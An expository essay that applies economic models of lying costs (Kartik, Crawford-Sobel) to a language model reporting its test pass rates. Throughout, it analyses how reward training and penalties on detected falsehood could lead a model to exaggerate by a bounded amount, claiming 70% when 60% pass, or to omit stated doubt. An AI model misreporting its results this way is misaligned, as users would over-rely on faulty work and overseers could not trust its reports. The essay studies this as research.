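# Lying Costs and Penalties on Detected Falsehood: Why They Predict Bounded Exaggeration

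## What lies between costless talk and hard evidence?

Strategic communication is the branch of economics that studies what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. Most of its models make one of two assumptions about false statements: either the speaker loses nothing by making them, or the speaker cannot make them at all. A lying cost, which falls between these two extremes, is a loss that the speaker bears for misstating a fact and that grows with the size of the misstatement. Tax fines, the labour of forging accounts and discomfort at telling a lie all work roughly this way. A developer who reduces a language model's training reward whenever a checker catches a falsehood may be creating a similar cost.

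Suppose a language model writes a program for a user and runs the program's tests, and 60% of them pass. The model then reports a pass rate to the user, who cannot see the test log and has to decide how much to rely on the code. Economists call the model the sender and the user the receiver. The sender's private information is its type, t, which here is the true pass rate of 0.6. Its claim, m, is the number it literally reports. The receiver then takes an action, a, which here is a level of reliance between 0 and 1. A user who relies on the code at 0.6 sets aside time to fix failures in four tests out of ten.

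The user does best when a equals t, but the model's reward is highest when a equals t + b, where b is the bias. The bias could be positive if users give higher ratings to reports with better news and the model's training rewards high ratings. With b = 0.1, a model whose code passes 60% of the tests gets the most reward when the user relies on the code as if 70% passed.

An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for what each type claims and one for how the receiver responds, such that neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone. The receiver's beliefs after each claim must also follow, by Bayes' rule, from which types make that claim. This is demanding because it assumes a user who does not know t but does know b and understands how senders with that bias behave.

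### When talk is cheap

In cheap talk any claim costs the sender the same, true or false. Suppose every type reported honestly and the user believed the reports. The model at 0.6 would then gain by claiming 0.7. Other types would gain by adding the same ten points, a user who foresaw this would subtract them, and the model would now do better to add twenty. Precise numbers never settle down. What survives, as Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved, is a coarse report: the sender in effect tells the receiver only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (The theorem stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it.)

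The standard worked example is the uniform-quadratic one. Every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own favourite action. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes on cheap talk, gives the condition that fixes the intervals. With two reports, "low" and "high", and a cutoff x between them, the user responds to "low" with the average of the low types, x/2, and to "high" with (1 + x)/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two reports, so its favourite action has to lie midway between the two responses:

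x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The user relies at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high", and the model with the 60% pass rate reports "high". The cutoff falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at b = 1/4. At that point no type reports "low", and the user relies at 0.5 regardless of the report, which economists call babbling. For smaller biases, more than two intervals are possible. Under Wolitzky's condition, each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, so reports about good code are the vaguest.

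The model loses from this too. At b = 0.1, the user's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling and zero under full honesty. The model's expected loss is higher than the user's by b², which is 0.01 here. Averaged over all the pass rates it might report, the model would therefore do better if it could commit to reporting truthfully. It cannot, because at any particular pass rate it gains by reporting a higher number.

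Cheap talk models also leave open which words carry the information, predicting only how much of it passes. If every sender swapped "high" for "low" and every receiver knew, the outcome would be the same. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, showed that any equilibrium of the 1982 model can take a truthful but vague form ("the pass rate is somewhere above 30%"), while any informative one can also take a form in which senders lie. The model therefore doesn't determine the size of exaggeration, the gap m − t between claim and truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that pure cheap talk has trouble explaining inflated language for this reason.

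### When the sender can prove its claim

In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold facts but cannot state false ones. An example is a model with a log that it can attach or leave out but cannot alter. If the model's results are poor, it can't pass for average by leaving out the log when the user thinks through why it is missing.

Suppose the model's pass rate is equally likely to be 20%, 60% or 90%, and the model gains from any increase in the user's reliance. If all three types withhold the log, the user relies at the average, about 57%. The 90% type can raise that to 90% by attaching its log, so it does. The remaining two types average 40%, so the 60% type does better by attaching its log too. Only the 20% type is then left without a log, so the user takes a missing log to mean a 20% pass rate. This chain of inferences is called unraveling. It doesn't matter whether the last type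 discloses, since the user knows its pass rate either way.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who states that a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A reader can likewise infer that exactly half the tests pass when a model writes "at least half the tests pass". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but not misreport it. In every equilibrium in which the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reports, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. The buyer is extremely skeptical and assumes that any missing information is bad.

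Two things can stop this unraveling. First, the receiver may not know that anything is being withheld. Milgrom's buyer can tell, but a user who is unsure whether the model ran the tests cannot, because a silent model may simply have no results. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can then be the only outcome. Second, people are less skeptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was in line with how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Full unraveling is therefore best treated as a benchmark for careful receivers.

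The two benchmarks still lead to opposite outcomes when the sender always prefers more reliance, whatever the truth. The user learns nothing if the sender can say anything, and everything if it can say only true things.

### What makes a lie costly

The assumption that senders cannot lie usually rests on an unstated penalty. Milgrom and Roberts, in a 1986 passage that Kartik quotes, defended it by pointing to penalties for perjury and false advertising that are "sufficiently sure and heavy that false reporting never pays". Sobel models the disclosure game similarly. The sender can make a false claim but loses a fixed amount K for doing so, and K is large enough that no type ever would. On this view, hard evidence is talk with a prohibitive penalty for lying, and an obvious case to study is one with a smaller penalty.

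Kartik studied it by adding one term to the cheap-talk model. In the uniform-quadratic example the sender's payoff becomes

−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)².

The first part is the same loss as before, from an action away from the sender's favourite. The second is the lying cost, and k is its intensity. At k = 0 the model is cheap talk again, and as k grows without limit, claims approach the truth. The lying cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so a very small exaggeration has almost no cost, and doubling an exaggeration quadruples its cost. If the true rate is 60%, for example, the lying cost is 0.01k for a claim of 70% and 0.04k for a claim of 80%.

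Where would such a cost come from? Kartik names three sources, and two of them had a literature of their own long before.

Audits are the most familiar arrangement between costless talk and hard evidence. Someone checks a share of the claims afterwards and penalises the senders of false ones. Allingham and Sandmo modelled this in 1972 for taxpayers who decide how much income to declare when the tax authority audits at random. In the test-report case, the user might rerun the tests on one report in ten. The sender then considers the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty. Such a scheme produces Kartik's rising cost if the chance of detection is fixed and the penalty rises more than in proportion to the lie.

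Falsifying a record can also take work. A manager who wants to overstate profits has to spend time and money falsifying the accounts. In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (1989), Lacker and Weinberg studied what contract two parties should sign when one of them can fake the outcome at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to fake sets a constant payment over a range of low outcomes. Above that range, the payment changes less than one for one with the outcome. The contract reduces the gain from faking without changing its cost. A model would face this type of cost if it had to doctor a test log before it could claim 80%, but not if it only had to type the number.

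The last source is a dislike of lying. Kartik cites experiments from the 2000s, including Gneezy (2005), which suggest that people are averse to lying even when a false message carries no direct cost. Whether language models have anything comparable is an empirical question, and the word "dislike" should not be taken as evidence either way.

In all three cases, Kartik's cost depends only on the claim and the truth, not on what the receiver ends up believing. This is natural for an auditor, who compares a tax return with a bank statement regardless of whether the return misled anyone.

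### Lying and deceiving

The cost attaches to claims, not beliefs, so the two need separate names. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the sender takes to be the truth. If a model has a log showing that 60% of the tests pass, "80% of the tests pass" is a lie, and so is "between 70% and 90% pass". "At least half pass" is true, though not the whole truth. Many philosophers since Augustine have required an intention to deceive, but Sobel deliberately leaves out both intent and the listener, so that one can judge a statement without a theory of how the audience will take it. The definition still depends on the sender's own information, so a model that misreads its log and reports 80% has made a false statement but has not lied in Sobel's sense. Comparing reports with logs can't distinguish that mistake from a lie.

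Deception loosely means causing the receiver to hold a false belief. Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, the beliefs a deceptive message produces are a mixture of the beliefs the better message would have produced and some beliefs that assign the truth zero probability. A receiver who ignores every message may have badly wrong beliefs, but no message has deceived them, because no other message would have changed those beliefs.

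Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Suppose users know that models of this kind add ten points to every pass rate. If the model reports 70%, the user subtracts ten and believes 60%, so the lie deceives nobody. Sobel mentions "puffery" as a name for this, with inflated letters of recommendation as an example. Now suppose the model writes "every test of the login module passes", which is true, but leaves out the payment module, where all the failures are. A user who concludes that the code is nearly finished holds a false belief that the plain figure of 60% would have prevented. Misleading someone this way, without lying, is usually called paltering.

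### Where a penalty enters training

Developers train language models with rewards in repeated rounds. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several responses to a prompt. Each response gets a score from a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers often add KL regularization, which penalizes the policy for moving far from a reference model, usually the version they started from. To penalize detected falsehoods, developers subtract from a response's score when a checker catches a false claim. The checker might rerun the tests, or it might be a lie detector, a classifier that flags deceptive outputs, often using the model's internal activations.

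Suppose, for example, that raters' approval equals the claimed pass rate, so an honest report of 60% scores 0.60 and a false report of 80% scores 0.80. Suppose also that the checker catches three in ten false reports and deducts 0.5 from each one it catches. The false report then averages 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The penalty removes three quarters of the gain from lying, but training still favours the false report because it scores higher on average than the honest one.

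This looks a lot like Kartik's first source of lying costs, the audit with a fine, but the penalty in the example is the same for a claim of 61% as for a claim of 100%, while Kartik's cost rises with the gap between claim and truth. A lie detector responds to signs of deception, which may not track that gap. Kartik's sender also works out its best claim given a receiver who anticipates it, whereas training only makes high-scoring responses more frequent, and the scorer may not anticipate anything.

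If a penalty on detected falsehood acts as a lying cost, Kartik's model predicts that a moderate penalty should leave the model with the 60% pass rate overstating that rate by a limited amount. The user would then have reason to discount the figure.

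## Why does a cost of lying lead to exaggeration and not to honesty?

Honest reporting fails in Kartik's model because a very small lie is almost free, however large k is. Take a bias of 0.3, so that the model's reward is highest when the user relies on the code 30 points more than the pass rate warrants, and set k to 1. Suppose the user believes every report. A model whose code passes 59% of the tests then gains 0.0059 by claiming 60%, because the user's action moves closer to the one the model favours. The lying cost is 0.0001. At k = 4 it is 0.0004, and the lie still pays. In general, an exaggeration of size x gains 2bx − x² from a trusting user and costs kx², so it pays whenever x is below 2b/(1 + k). Raising k shrinks the range of profitable lies but never closes it. (A fixed charge on every lie, however small, would work differently.)

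The user won't stay trusting. Against a user who believes everything, the model's best exaggeration at k = 1 is 15 points. A user who foresees this subtracts 15 points, and the model then does best to add 22.5. If the user subtracts 22.5, the model adds 26.25. In cheap talk this never ends, because each round adds the full bias again. With a lying cost, each extra point adds a larger penalty than the last, so the steps get smaller. When the user subtracts s, the model's best exaggeration is (b + s)/(1 + k), which equals s only when s = b/k, or 30 points here. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) proves a convergence result of this kind for a related formal model with imprecise language. The result holds whether the receiver starts out fully trusting the report or ignoring it.

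Once the user expects exaggeration, telling the truth gives the model a higher loss than exaggerating. In the equilibrium derived below, a model with a 30% pass rate claims 55%, and the user correctly concludes that the rate is 30%. If this model honestly claimed 30%, the user would mistake it for a model with an 11% pass rate, which also claims 30%, and would rely on the code at 0.11. The honest model would avoid the lying cost, but its total loss would be 0.240, compared with 0.154 if it claimed 55%.

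### How much each type exaggerates

Types separate when each makes a different claim, and pool when several make the same one. If all types in some range separate, the user can work backwards from the claim m(t) to the truth t. A sender of type t could still pass for another type s by claiming m(s), and its payoff would then be

−(s − t − b)² − k(m(s) − t)².

For the sender to prefer its own claim, this expression has to be highest at s = t. Setting its derivative to zero there gives

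2b − 2k(m − t)m′(t) = 0, or m′(t) = b / (k(m − t)).

The term 2b is the gain from seeming slightly better than one is, and the other term is the extra lying cost of the higher claim needed to seem so. If better types make higher claims, m′ is positive, so m − t must be positive too. Every type inside a separating range therefore exaggerates. Kartik proves this for a much wider class of payoffs than the quadratic one.

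The equation needs a starting point. A model that fails every test has no worse type to distinguish itself from, so Kartik lets it claim 0% and pay nothing. Higher starting points would satisfy the same equation, but they would make every type pay more for the same information. To solve the equation, write x for the exaggeration m − t and treat it as a function of the claim. Then dt/dm = kx/b, so dx/dm = 1 − kx/b, and with x = 0 at m = 0 the solution is

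m − t = (b/k)(1 − exp(−km/b)).

Exaggeration therefore starts at zero, grows quickly and levels off just under b/k. At b = 0.3 and k = 1, a model with a 1% pass rate claims 8%. If it claimed slightly less, the lying cost would be low enough for models with lower pass rates to make the same claim. At an exaggeration of exactly b/k, the added lying cost of copying the model with the next higher pass rate would equal the gain, so claims could rise one for one with the true pass rate.

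The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the bias b to the cost k. Doubling k or halving b halves the ceiling. With the smaller bias of 0.1 from the previous section and k = 1, the model with the 60% pass rate reports a pass rate of almost exactly 70%, and the user subtracts ten points.

### Where the scale ends

A pass rate can't exceed 100%. Every separating type above the bottom has to exaggerate, but a model that passes every test has no higher claim to make. If one follows the formula upwards, the claim reaches 100% when the true rate is

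1 − (b/k)(1 − exp(−k/b)),

which is about 71% at b = 0.3 and k = 1. Types above that have no claims left with which to set themselves apart. This is the reasoning behind Kartik's first theorem: in no equilibrium where claims rise with type do all types separate, for any k. When the truth is the cheapest claim for every type, as it is here, the result extends to all equilibria, including those in which senders randomise.

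The upper limit of the scale therefore prevents full separation. If claims could go up to 130%, the 30 points of exaggeration would fit and every type could separate. Kartik notes in a footnote that, more generally, full separation is possible if there is some room above the claim with the lowest lying cost for the highest type and k is large enough.

The types near the top pool on the claim of 100%. The pool starts below 71%, because claiming 100% becomes attractive before the other claims run out. Let c be the lowest pass rate in the pool. A user who hears "100%" can infer only that the rate lies between c and 1, and relies at the average, (1 + c)/2. The type at c must be indifferent between joining the pool and revealing itself:

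b² + k·x(c)² = ((1 − c)/2 − b)² + k(1 − c)².

The left side is the model's loss from revealing itself, and the right side is its loss from claiming 100%. For b = 0.3 and k = 1, the solution is c ≈ 0.599. If a model at this cutoff claims 88%, the user relies at 0.60. If it claims 100%, the user relies at 0.80, much nearer the model's target of 0.90. Claiming 100% has twice the lying cost (0.161 against 0.081), but the user's higher reliance offsets the difference, so the total loss is about 0.171 either way. The model with the 60% pass rate is just above the cutoff, so it claims 100%.

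No model claims anything between 88% and 100%, so the user never sees a claim of 95%, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to conclude from one. Kartik uses a criterion from Bernheim and Severinov, under which the user attributes an unexpected claim to the type with the most to gain from making it, here the type at the cutoff. The user then sets reliance at 0.60 after a claim of 95% and at 0.80 after a claim of 100%, so no model has a reason to claim 95%.

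Kartik shows that the only equilibria that satisfy this criterion are those in which low types separate and high types pool on the top claim. He doesn't rule out other equilibria that fail it. Full separation is impossible with or without the criterion, but the exact shape of the pool depends on it.

The gap below 100% looks like the more fragile prediction. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studies senders whose lying cost depends on how far a claim is from a private benchmark, such as an analyst's own valuation model, rather than from the truth. Pooling at the ends of the scale can remain, but the claim with the lowest lying cost now differs among senders who face the same truth, so their claims fill the gaps in between. If two models with identical code could count different tests as passes, we would expect some claims of 95%.

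Types that separate exaggerate by at most b/k, but types in the pool can exaggerate by more. The model at the cutoff, for example, exaggerates by 40 points, while b/k is 30. When there is a single pool, as there must be for any bias of at least 1/4, the indifference condition implies that no type exaggerates by more than about 1.62 times b/k.

In this equilibrium, only the model that fails every test and the model that passes every test make true claims. The user relies on the second model's perfect code at only 0.80, because models with 60% or 70% pass rates also claim "100%".

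### What a higher cost changes

The same equations give the outcome for any intensity. With b = 0.3:

| Intensity k | Ceiling b/k | Claim of the 30% model | Pool starts at a true rate of | User's reliance after "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 6 or more | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 100% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 55% | 60% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 37% | 88% | 0.94 |

When k is 0.05 or less, every model claims 100% and the user learns nothing. The threshold comes from the worst type, a model that fails every test. Its ideal level of user reliance is 0.3, so reliance of 0.5 (0.2 away) is better for it than reliance of zero (0.3 away). Measured in squared distance, the gain is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, and this model's lying cost for claiming 100% is exactly k. In general, an equilibrium in which every type claims 100% exists when b is at least k + 1/4.

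Cheap talk conveys information only if the bias b is below 1/4. A lying cost of intensity k raises that limit to k + 1/4. At a bias of 0.3, for example, cheap talk conveys nothing, but with k = 1 the user learns the exact pass rate of every model below 60%. For a given bias, the pool of models the user cannot tell apart shrinks steadily as k rises past the threshold.

As k grows without limit, claims converge to the truth and the pool shrinks towards the single type at 100%. This holds in every equilibrium, not just those with Kartik's pattern, because the cost of any given lie grows in proportion to k, while the gain is bounded by the user's reliance, which always lies between 0 and 1. But claims become completely honest only in the limit, and at k = 4 nearly every model still exaggerates, most of them by about seven points.

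Kartik applies this to the question of whether a user in an organisation should ask the model for a report or let it decide. If the model sets the level of reliance, it chooses t + b and the user loses b². Dessein showed in 2002 that delegating is better for the user than cheap talk whenever the bias is small enough for cheap talk to be informative. For b = 0.1, the user loses 0.01 by delegating and 0.031 by listening to cheap talk. With a lying cost of k = 1, the user loses only about 0.0002 by listening. Kartik finds numerically that in this example an intensity of 1/4 is enough to make listening better than delegating at every bias. So a user who can impose even a moderate lying cost has much less reason to delegate.

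### Scales with no top

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that all types can separate when the scale has no upper end to force pooling. In its model the truth can be any number from zero upwards, as when a financial analyst forecasts a share price. With quadratic payoffs, the sender follows the same formula as before but never runs out of claims. For any k above zero there is an equilibrium in which the receiver recovers the exact truth from every claim, and exaggeration approaches b/k as the truth gets larger.

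The two models disagree most when k is close to zero. With a bias of 0.3 and a k of 0.01, the receiver learns nothing on a scale from 0% to 100%. On an unbounded scale, the receiver learns everything, but senders with high types exaggerate by almost 30 units, even though they and the receiver disagree about the action by only 0.3 units. Each of these senders bears a lying cost of nearly b²/k, or 9, which is about a hundred times the loss of 0.09 from the disagreement itself. This cost grows without limit as k approaches zero. Bertomeu and Cheynel find the same in their setting and remark that a sender in this position would probably refuse to communicate if it had the choice.

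I therefore wouldn't take the unbounded model as evidence that tiny penalties work well, because it assumes that senders can inflate without limit and that receivers will keep correcting for the inflation however absurd the claims become. The model is more useful for larger penalties. Kartik and colleagues point out that on a bounded scale, the share of types in the pool shrinks toward zero as the scale gets longer. The width of the pool depends mainly on b/k. With b = 0.3 and k = 1, it covers the top 40% of a scale from 0 to 1, but only the top 4% of a scale from 0 to 10. Pooling should matter most for claims on short scales with a hard maximum, such as percentages and star ratings, when the bias is large relative to the scale.

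### When the cost almost disappears

With a bias of 0.3, the user learns nothing whether k is zero or just above it. With smaller biases, cheap talk has several equilibria. At b = 0.1, one is the equilibrium from the previous section, in which the user learns whether the pass rate is above or below 30%. Another is a babbling equilibrium, in which the user learns nothing. Economists usually assume that the more informative one will occur, but cheap talk by itself gives no firm reason for this.

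Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, show that very small lying costs give a reason to select some cheap-talk equilibria over others. Their condition, "no incentive to separate", requires that the lowest type do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its type. At b = 0.1, the lowest type wants the user to rely at 0.1. Babbling fails the condition because it gives this type 0.5, which is further from 0.1 than the zero it would get by revealing itself. The two-report equilibrium meets the condition because it gives this type 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than zero is. Chen and colleagues prove that as lying costs vanish, the equilibria of the game with lying costs can approach only cheap-talk equilibria that meet the condition. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the most informative equilibrium meets it.

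Babbling, where every type makes the same claim, is not an equilibrium at b = 0.1 for any positive lying cost k, provided the user never relies less after a higher claim. If the common claim is above 0%, the model that fails every test does better to admit it. Admitting it removes the lying cost, and the user relies no more than before, which suits a model whose favourite level of reliance is 0.1. If the common claim is 0%, the model that passes every test does better to claim 100%. That claim is true, so it carries no lying cost, and the user relies at least as much as before.

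The proof requires that claims rise with type and that reliance rise with claims. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether, in general, equilibria without this ordering could violate the condition in the limit. The lying cost must rise as claims move away from the truth, but it need not be quadratic or even smooth.

The user then gets the same information as in the best cheap talk equilibrium, but the reports need not use the same words. Kartik shows that for small enough k there is an equilibrium in which every type claims 100%, so the number is uninformative, but the user still learns from the wording whether the true rate is above or below 30%. Models below 30% might write "100% of the tests pass" and those above it "all the tests pass, without exception". Both phrases state the same number, so a model's lying cost is the same with either, and the choice between them works as pure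 cheap talk. At b = 0.1, such an equilibrium exists for any k up to 0.0075.

*Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) uses a vanishing lying cost for a similar purpose. In its model, bidders tell a seller how much they value an item before the sale. Low-value bidders would otherwise be indifferent about what to report, but a small lying cost makes them report truthfully, while all bidders above a threshold report exactly the threshold value. The pattern resembles Kartik's, except that the low types don't exaggerate. Low types exaggerate only if they gain from seeming slightly better than they are, and here a low-value bidder who passes for a threshold bidder gets no benefit from the sale.

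### Adding the option of silence

So far the sender has had to name a number. In verifiable disclosure, the other benchmark, the sender can stay silent. To connect the two, Kartik adds a message equivalent to silence, which carries no lying cost for any type. He also assumes a bias large enough that every type wants the user to rely as much as possible. In the uniform-quadratic example, b must then be at least 1, so the figures for b = 0.3 don't apply here.

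The earlier equilibrium still holds when the model can stay silent. The user assumes that a silent model is the worst possible type and sets reliance to zero. Telling the truth also carries no lying cost and leads to at least as much reliance, so silence is never better than the truth. Almost every type does better still by exaggerating. No type therefore withholds, the low types exaggerate and separate, and the high types pool at 100%.

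As k rises, the outcome moves from babbling to full disclosure. At b = 1, all models claim 100% when k is at most 0.75, so the user learns nothing. The pool starts at about 62% when k = 4 and at about 92% when k = 20. As k grows without limit, every model discloses the truth because the user would assume the worst of silence, which is the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

The same holds for vague claims. In Kartik's model, the sender can state a range, such as "between 50% and 80%", with no lying cost if the range contains the truth. For false ranges, one natural rule is that the lying cost grows with the distance from the truth to the nearest point of the range. If the user treats any range as a claim to be at its lowest point, no type gains from being vague.

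This version has other equilibria, including one in which every type stays silent and the user ignores whatever anyone says. Standard refinements rule it out for any positive k, because they restrict what the user can believe about a sender who speaks up. As with the pool, the progression from babbling to unraveling depends on how receivers interpret unexpected messages.

### Who pays for the exaggeration

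In the separating range, exaggeration doesn't change what the user does. At b = 0.3 and k = 1, the model with the 30% pass rate claims 55% and bears a lying cost of 0.064. The user relies at 0.30, exactly as after an honest report from a model known to be honest. The model bears the cost without misleading the user, but if it honestly claimed 30%, the user would take it for a model with an 11% pass rate. Kartik calls this an "inescapable inefficiency" and compares it to Spence's account of education, in which workers pay for schooling that teaches them nothing useful because employers would think less of them without it.

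The losses below are for b = 0.3, averaged over all pass rates. The sender's total includes the 0.09 that it always loses on average because the user doesn't share its bias.

| Intensity k | User's expected loss | Sender's expected lying cost | Sender's total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.151 |
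| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.111 |

A weak penalty is the worst of these arrangements for the sender. At k = 0.05, the sender incurs the lying cost but conveys no more than it would without one. As k rises, more types separate and the sender's claims become more informative. This benefits the sender too, because on average it loses as much from the user's mistakes as the user does. Above about k = 0.5, a sender that didn't yet know its pass rate would choose to face the lying cost rather than have none.

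The total cost of lying also falls once k is high. A separating type near the ceiling exaggerates by b/k, which costs it k(b/k)², or b²/k. With b = 0.3, raising k from 1 to 4 therefore cuts this type's cost to a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0225. The exaggeration shrinks to a quarter, so its square shrinks to a sixteenth, which more than offsets the fourfold rise in k.

A lying cost is a waste for society when it uses up resources, such as the hours a manager spends doctoring accounts. A fine is not a waste, because it moves money from the sender to someone else.

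The user's only loss comes from the pool. At k = 1, a user who hears "100%" relies at 0.80, which is too much for the model with the 60% pass rate and too little for the one that passes every test. These errors cancel on average, so the user isn't systematically misled if they know the bias and the lying cost and subtract the exaggeration.

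## Who is misled when exaggeration is bounded?

Below the pool at 100%, the user in Kartik's equilibrium subtracts the exaggeration, so they can still infer from a false claim of 70% that the true pass rate is 60%. This correction is hard to make, and a user who believes the 70% figure will rely too much on the code. Limiting exaggeration limits that user's error but doesn't remove it.

### Receivers who believe what they read

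Kartik and colleagues also study receivers who are credulous, meaning that they take claims literally. In one of their examples, the sender addresses a whole group and cares only about the group's average response, as a financial analyst might when publishing a forecast to a market. False forecasts carry no penalty. A share α of investors believes the forecast m, and the rest know how the analyst inflates and work back to the true value t. The analyst wants the average response to be t + b, and gets it by choosing the m that satisfies

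(1 − α)t + αm = t + b, or m = t + b/α.

Suppose b = 1, α = 1/4, and the true value is 50. The analyst forecasts 54. Three quarters of the investors subtract 4 and act on 50, while the credulous quarter act on 54. The average response is 51, which is what the analyst wants, and the credulous investors are wrong by 4. If the analyst forecast 55, the careful investors would infer 51 and the average would rise to 52, which is more than the analyst wants.

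The credulous investors' error is four times the conflict of interest that causes it, because they have to move the average on their own. It also grows as they become rarer. If half the market is credulous, each credulous investor is wrong by 2, and if a tenth is, by 10. Measured in squared errors, the loss to the whole market is b²/α, so teaching some investors to discount makes the total loss larger. (This relies on a scale with no upper end and on investors who will believe any number. With b = 0.1 and α = 1/4 on a pass-rate scale, models would need 40 points of room, and those with pass rates above 60% wouldn't have it.)

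A rule-of-thumb discount doesn't protect anyone either. Suppose the credulous quarter of investors always subtracts two points from a forecast. The analyst then forecasts t + 6, and they are still wrong by 4. Their discount would help only if the analyst didn't know about it.

Unlike a sender in cheap talk, the analyst loses nothing by being biased, whatever the truth is, so it has no motive to reduce its bias. Kartik and colleagues suggest that this could justify regulation separating a bank's research from its investment business. Such regulation would protect naive investors and leave sophisticated ones as well informed as before.

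### One receiver who might be credulous

A language model usually answers one user at a time. If it relies on an average across users, an overreaction by one can't make up for an underreaction by another, because each conversation earns its own reward. The closer model is therefore one with a single receiver, who is credulous with probability q. A careful receiver takes some action a, and a credulous one sets the action equal to the claim m. The sender's expected payoff is

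−(1 − q)(a − t − b)² − q(m − t − b)².

Dividing by 1 − q leaves the sender's preferences unchanged and gives

−(a − t − b)² − [q/(1 − q)](m − t − b)².

This payoff is almost the same as the one with a lying cost in the previous sections, with k = q/(1 − q). Kartik uses this equivalence to bring credulous receivers into his model. A one-in-four chance that the receiver is credulous works like a lying cost of intensity 1/3, and an even chance works like an intensity of 1. The sender holds back because a credulous receiver who hears a very inflated claim will do more than even the sender wants.

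An ordinary lying cost is lowest when the claim is true, but this one is lowest at t + b, the action the sender would like best. As q approaches 1, k grows without limit and the sender's exaggeration approaches b, whereas with an ordinary lying cost it would approach zero as k grew.

For b = 1 and q = 1/4, the sender exaggerates by 4 units, the same as the analyst with a market. This is the 1 unit at which its lying cost is lowest, plus b/k, which is 3. The careful receiver does 1 unit less than the sender wants and the credulous receiver does 3 units more, so the sender has an expected loss of 3, while the analyst lost nothing. Kartik and colleagues add that the receiver need not be credulous, as long as the sender thinks it is.

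### A grader that never discounts

During training, the party that responds to a claim is usually a grader whose scoring rule stays fixed while the policy changes. It doesn't work out what a claim of 70% implies about the true rate. Suppose it adds g to the reward for each unit claimed, and the expected penalty for a false claim rises with the square of the exaggeration. The reward is then

g·m − k(m − t)².

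Raising the claim slightly gains g per unit and costs 2k(m − t) per unit, so the reward is highest at

m − t = g/(2k).

In the earlier example, raters' approval equalled the claimed pass rate, which means g = 1. With k = 5, every model then does best to add ten points. The model with the 60% pass rate claims 70% and scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, compared with 0.60 for an honest report. A model that fails every test claims 10%, whereas in Kartik's equilibrium it tells the truth. Models above 90% run into the top of the scale and claim 100%. (These are the claims that maximise reward. Training may stop before it reaches them, and KL regularization also holds the policy back.)

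If a careful user replaces the grader, and the model's reward rises by g for each unit of the user's actual reliance, the condition for separating types is the one derived earlier with g in place of 2b. The b/k ceiling becomes g/(2k), which is again ten points. The lowest types still exaggerate by less than this. The pool of types claiming 100% now starts at about 84% instead of 90%. In between, the claims made to the grader and to the careful user are nearly identical. The model with the 60% pass rate claims 70% to both.

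The model's reward differs, however. The careful user relies at 0.60, so the model scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, because it incurs the penalty without gaining any reliance. With the fixed grader, the same exaggeration scores 0.05 more than honesty would.

If a share α of users is credulous and the rest are careful, and reward rises with their average reliance, exaggeration still approaches g/(2k) on the separating part of the scale, whatever the value of α. Raising the claim increases both groups' reliance by the same amount, because credulous users take the claim at face value and careful users subtract a constant. In this case, unlike the analyst's, users who learn to discount don't make things worse for those who haven't. The share α determines only how many people believe 70% when the truth is 60%.

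A developer might try to correct for inflation in the grader by deducting ten points from every claimed pass rate before scoring it. This would not change which claim scores best, because every response to the prompt loses the same ten points. Crediting only 80% of the claimed number would lower g to 0.8 and the exaggeration to eight points. People who later use the model would not learn from either change how much to subtract from its claims.

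### Do users discount what language models say?

Experiments so far suggest that many users initially take a model's confidence roughly at face value. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Stated doubt, such as "I am not sure", lowered their confidence a good deal. That response is sensible when the speaker is honest, but it also means that a model can raise users' confidence by leaving the doubt out.

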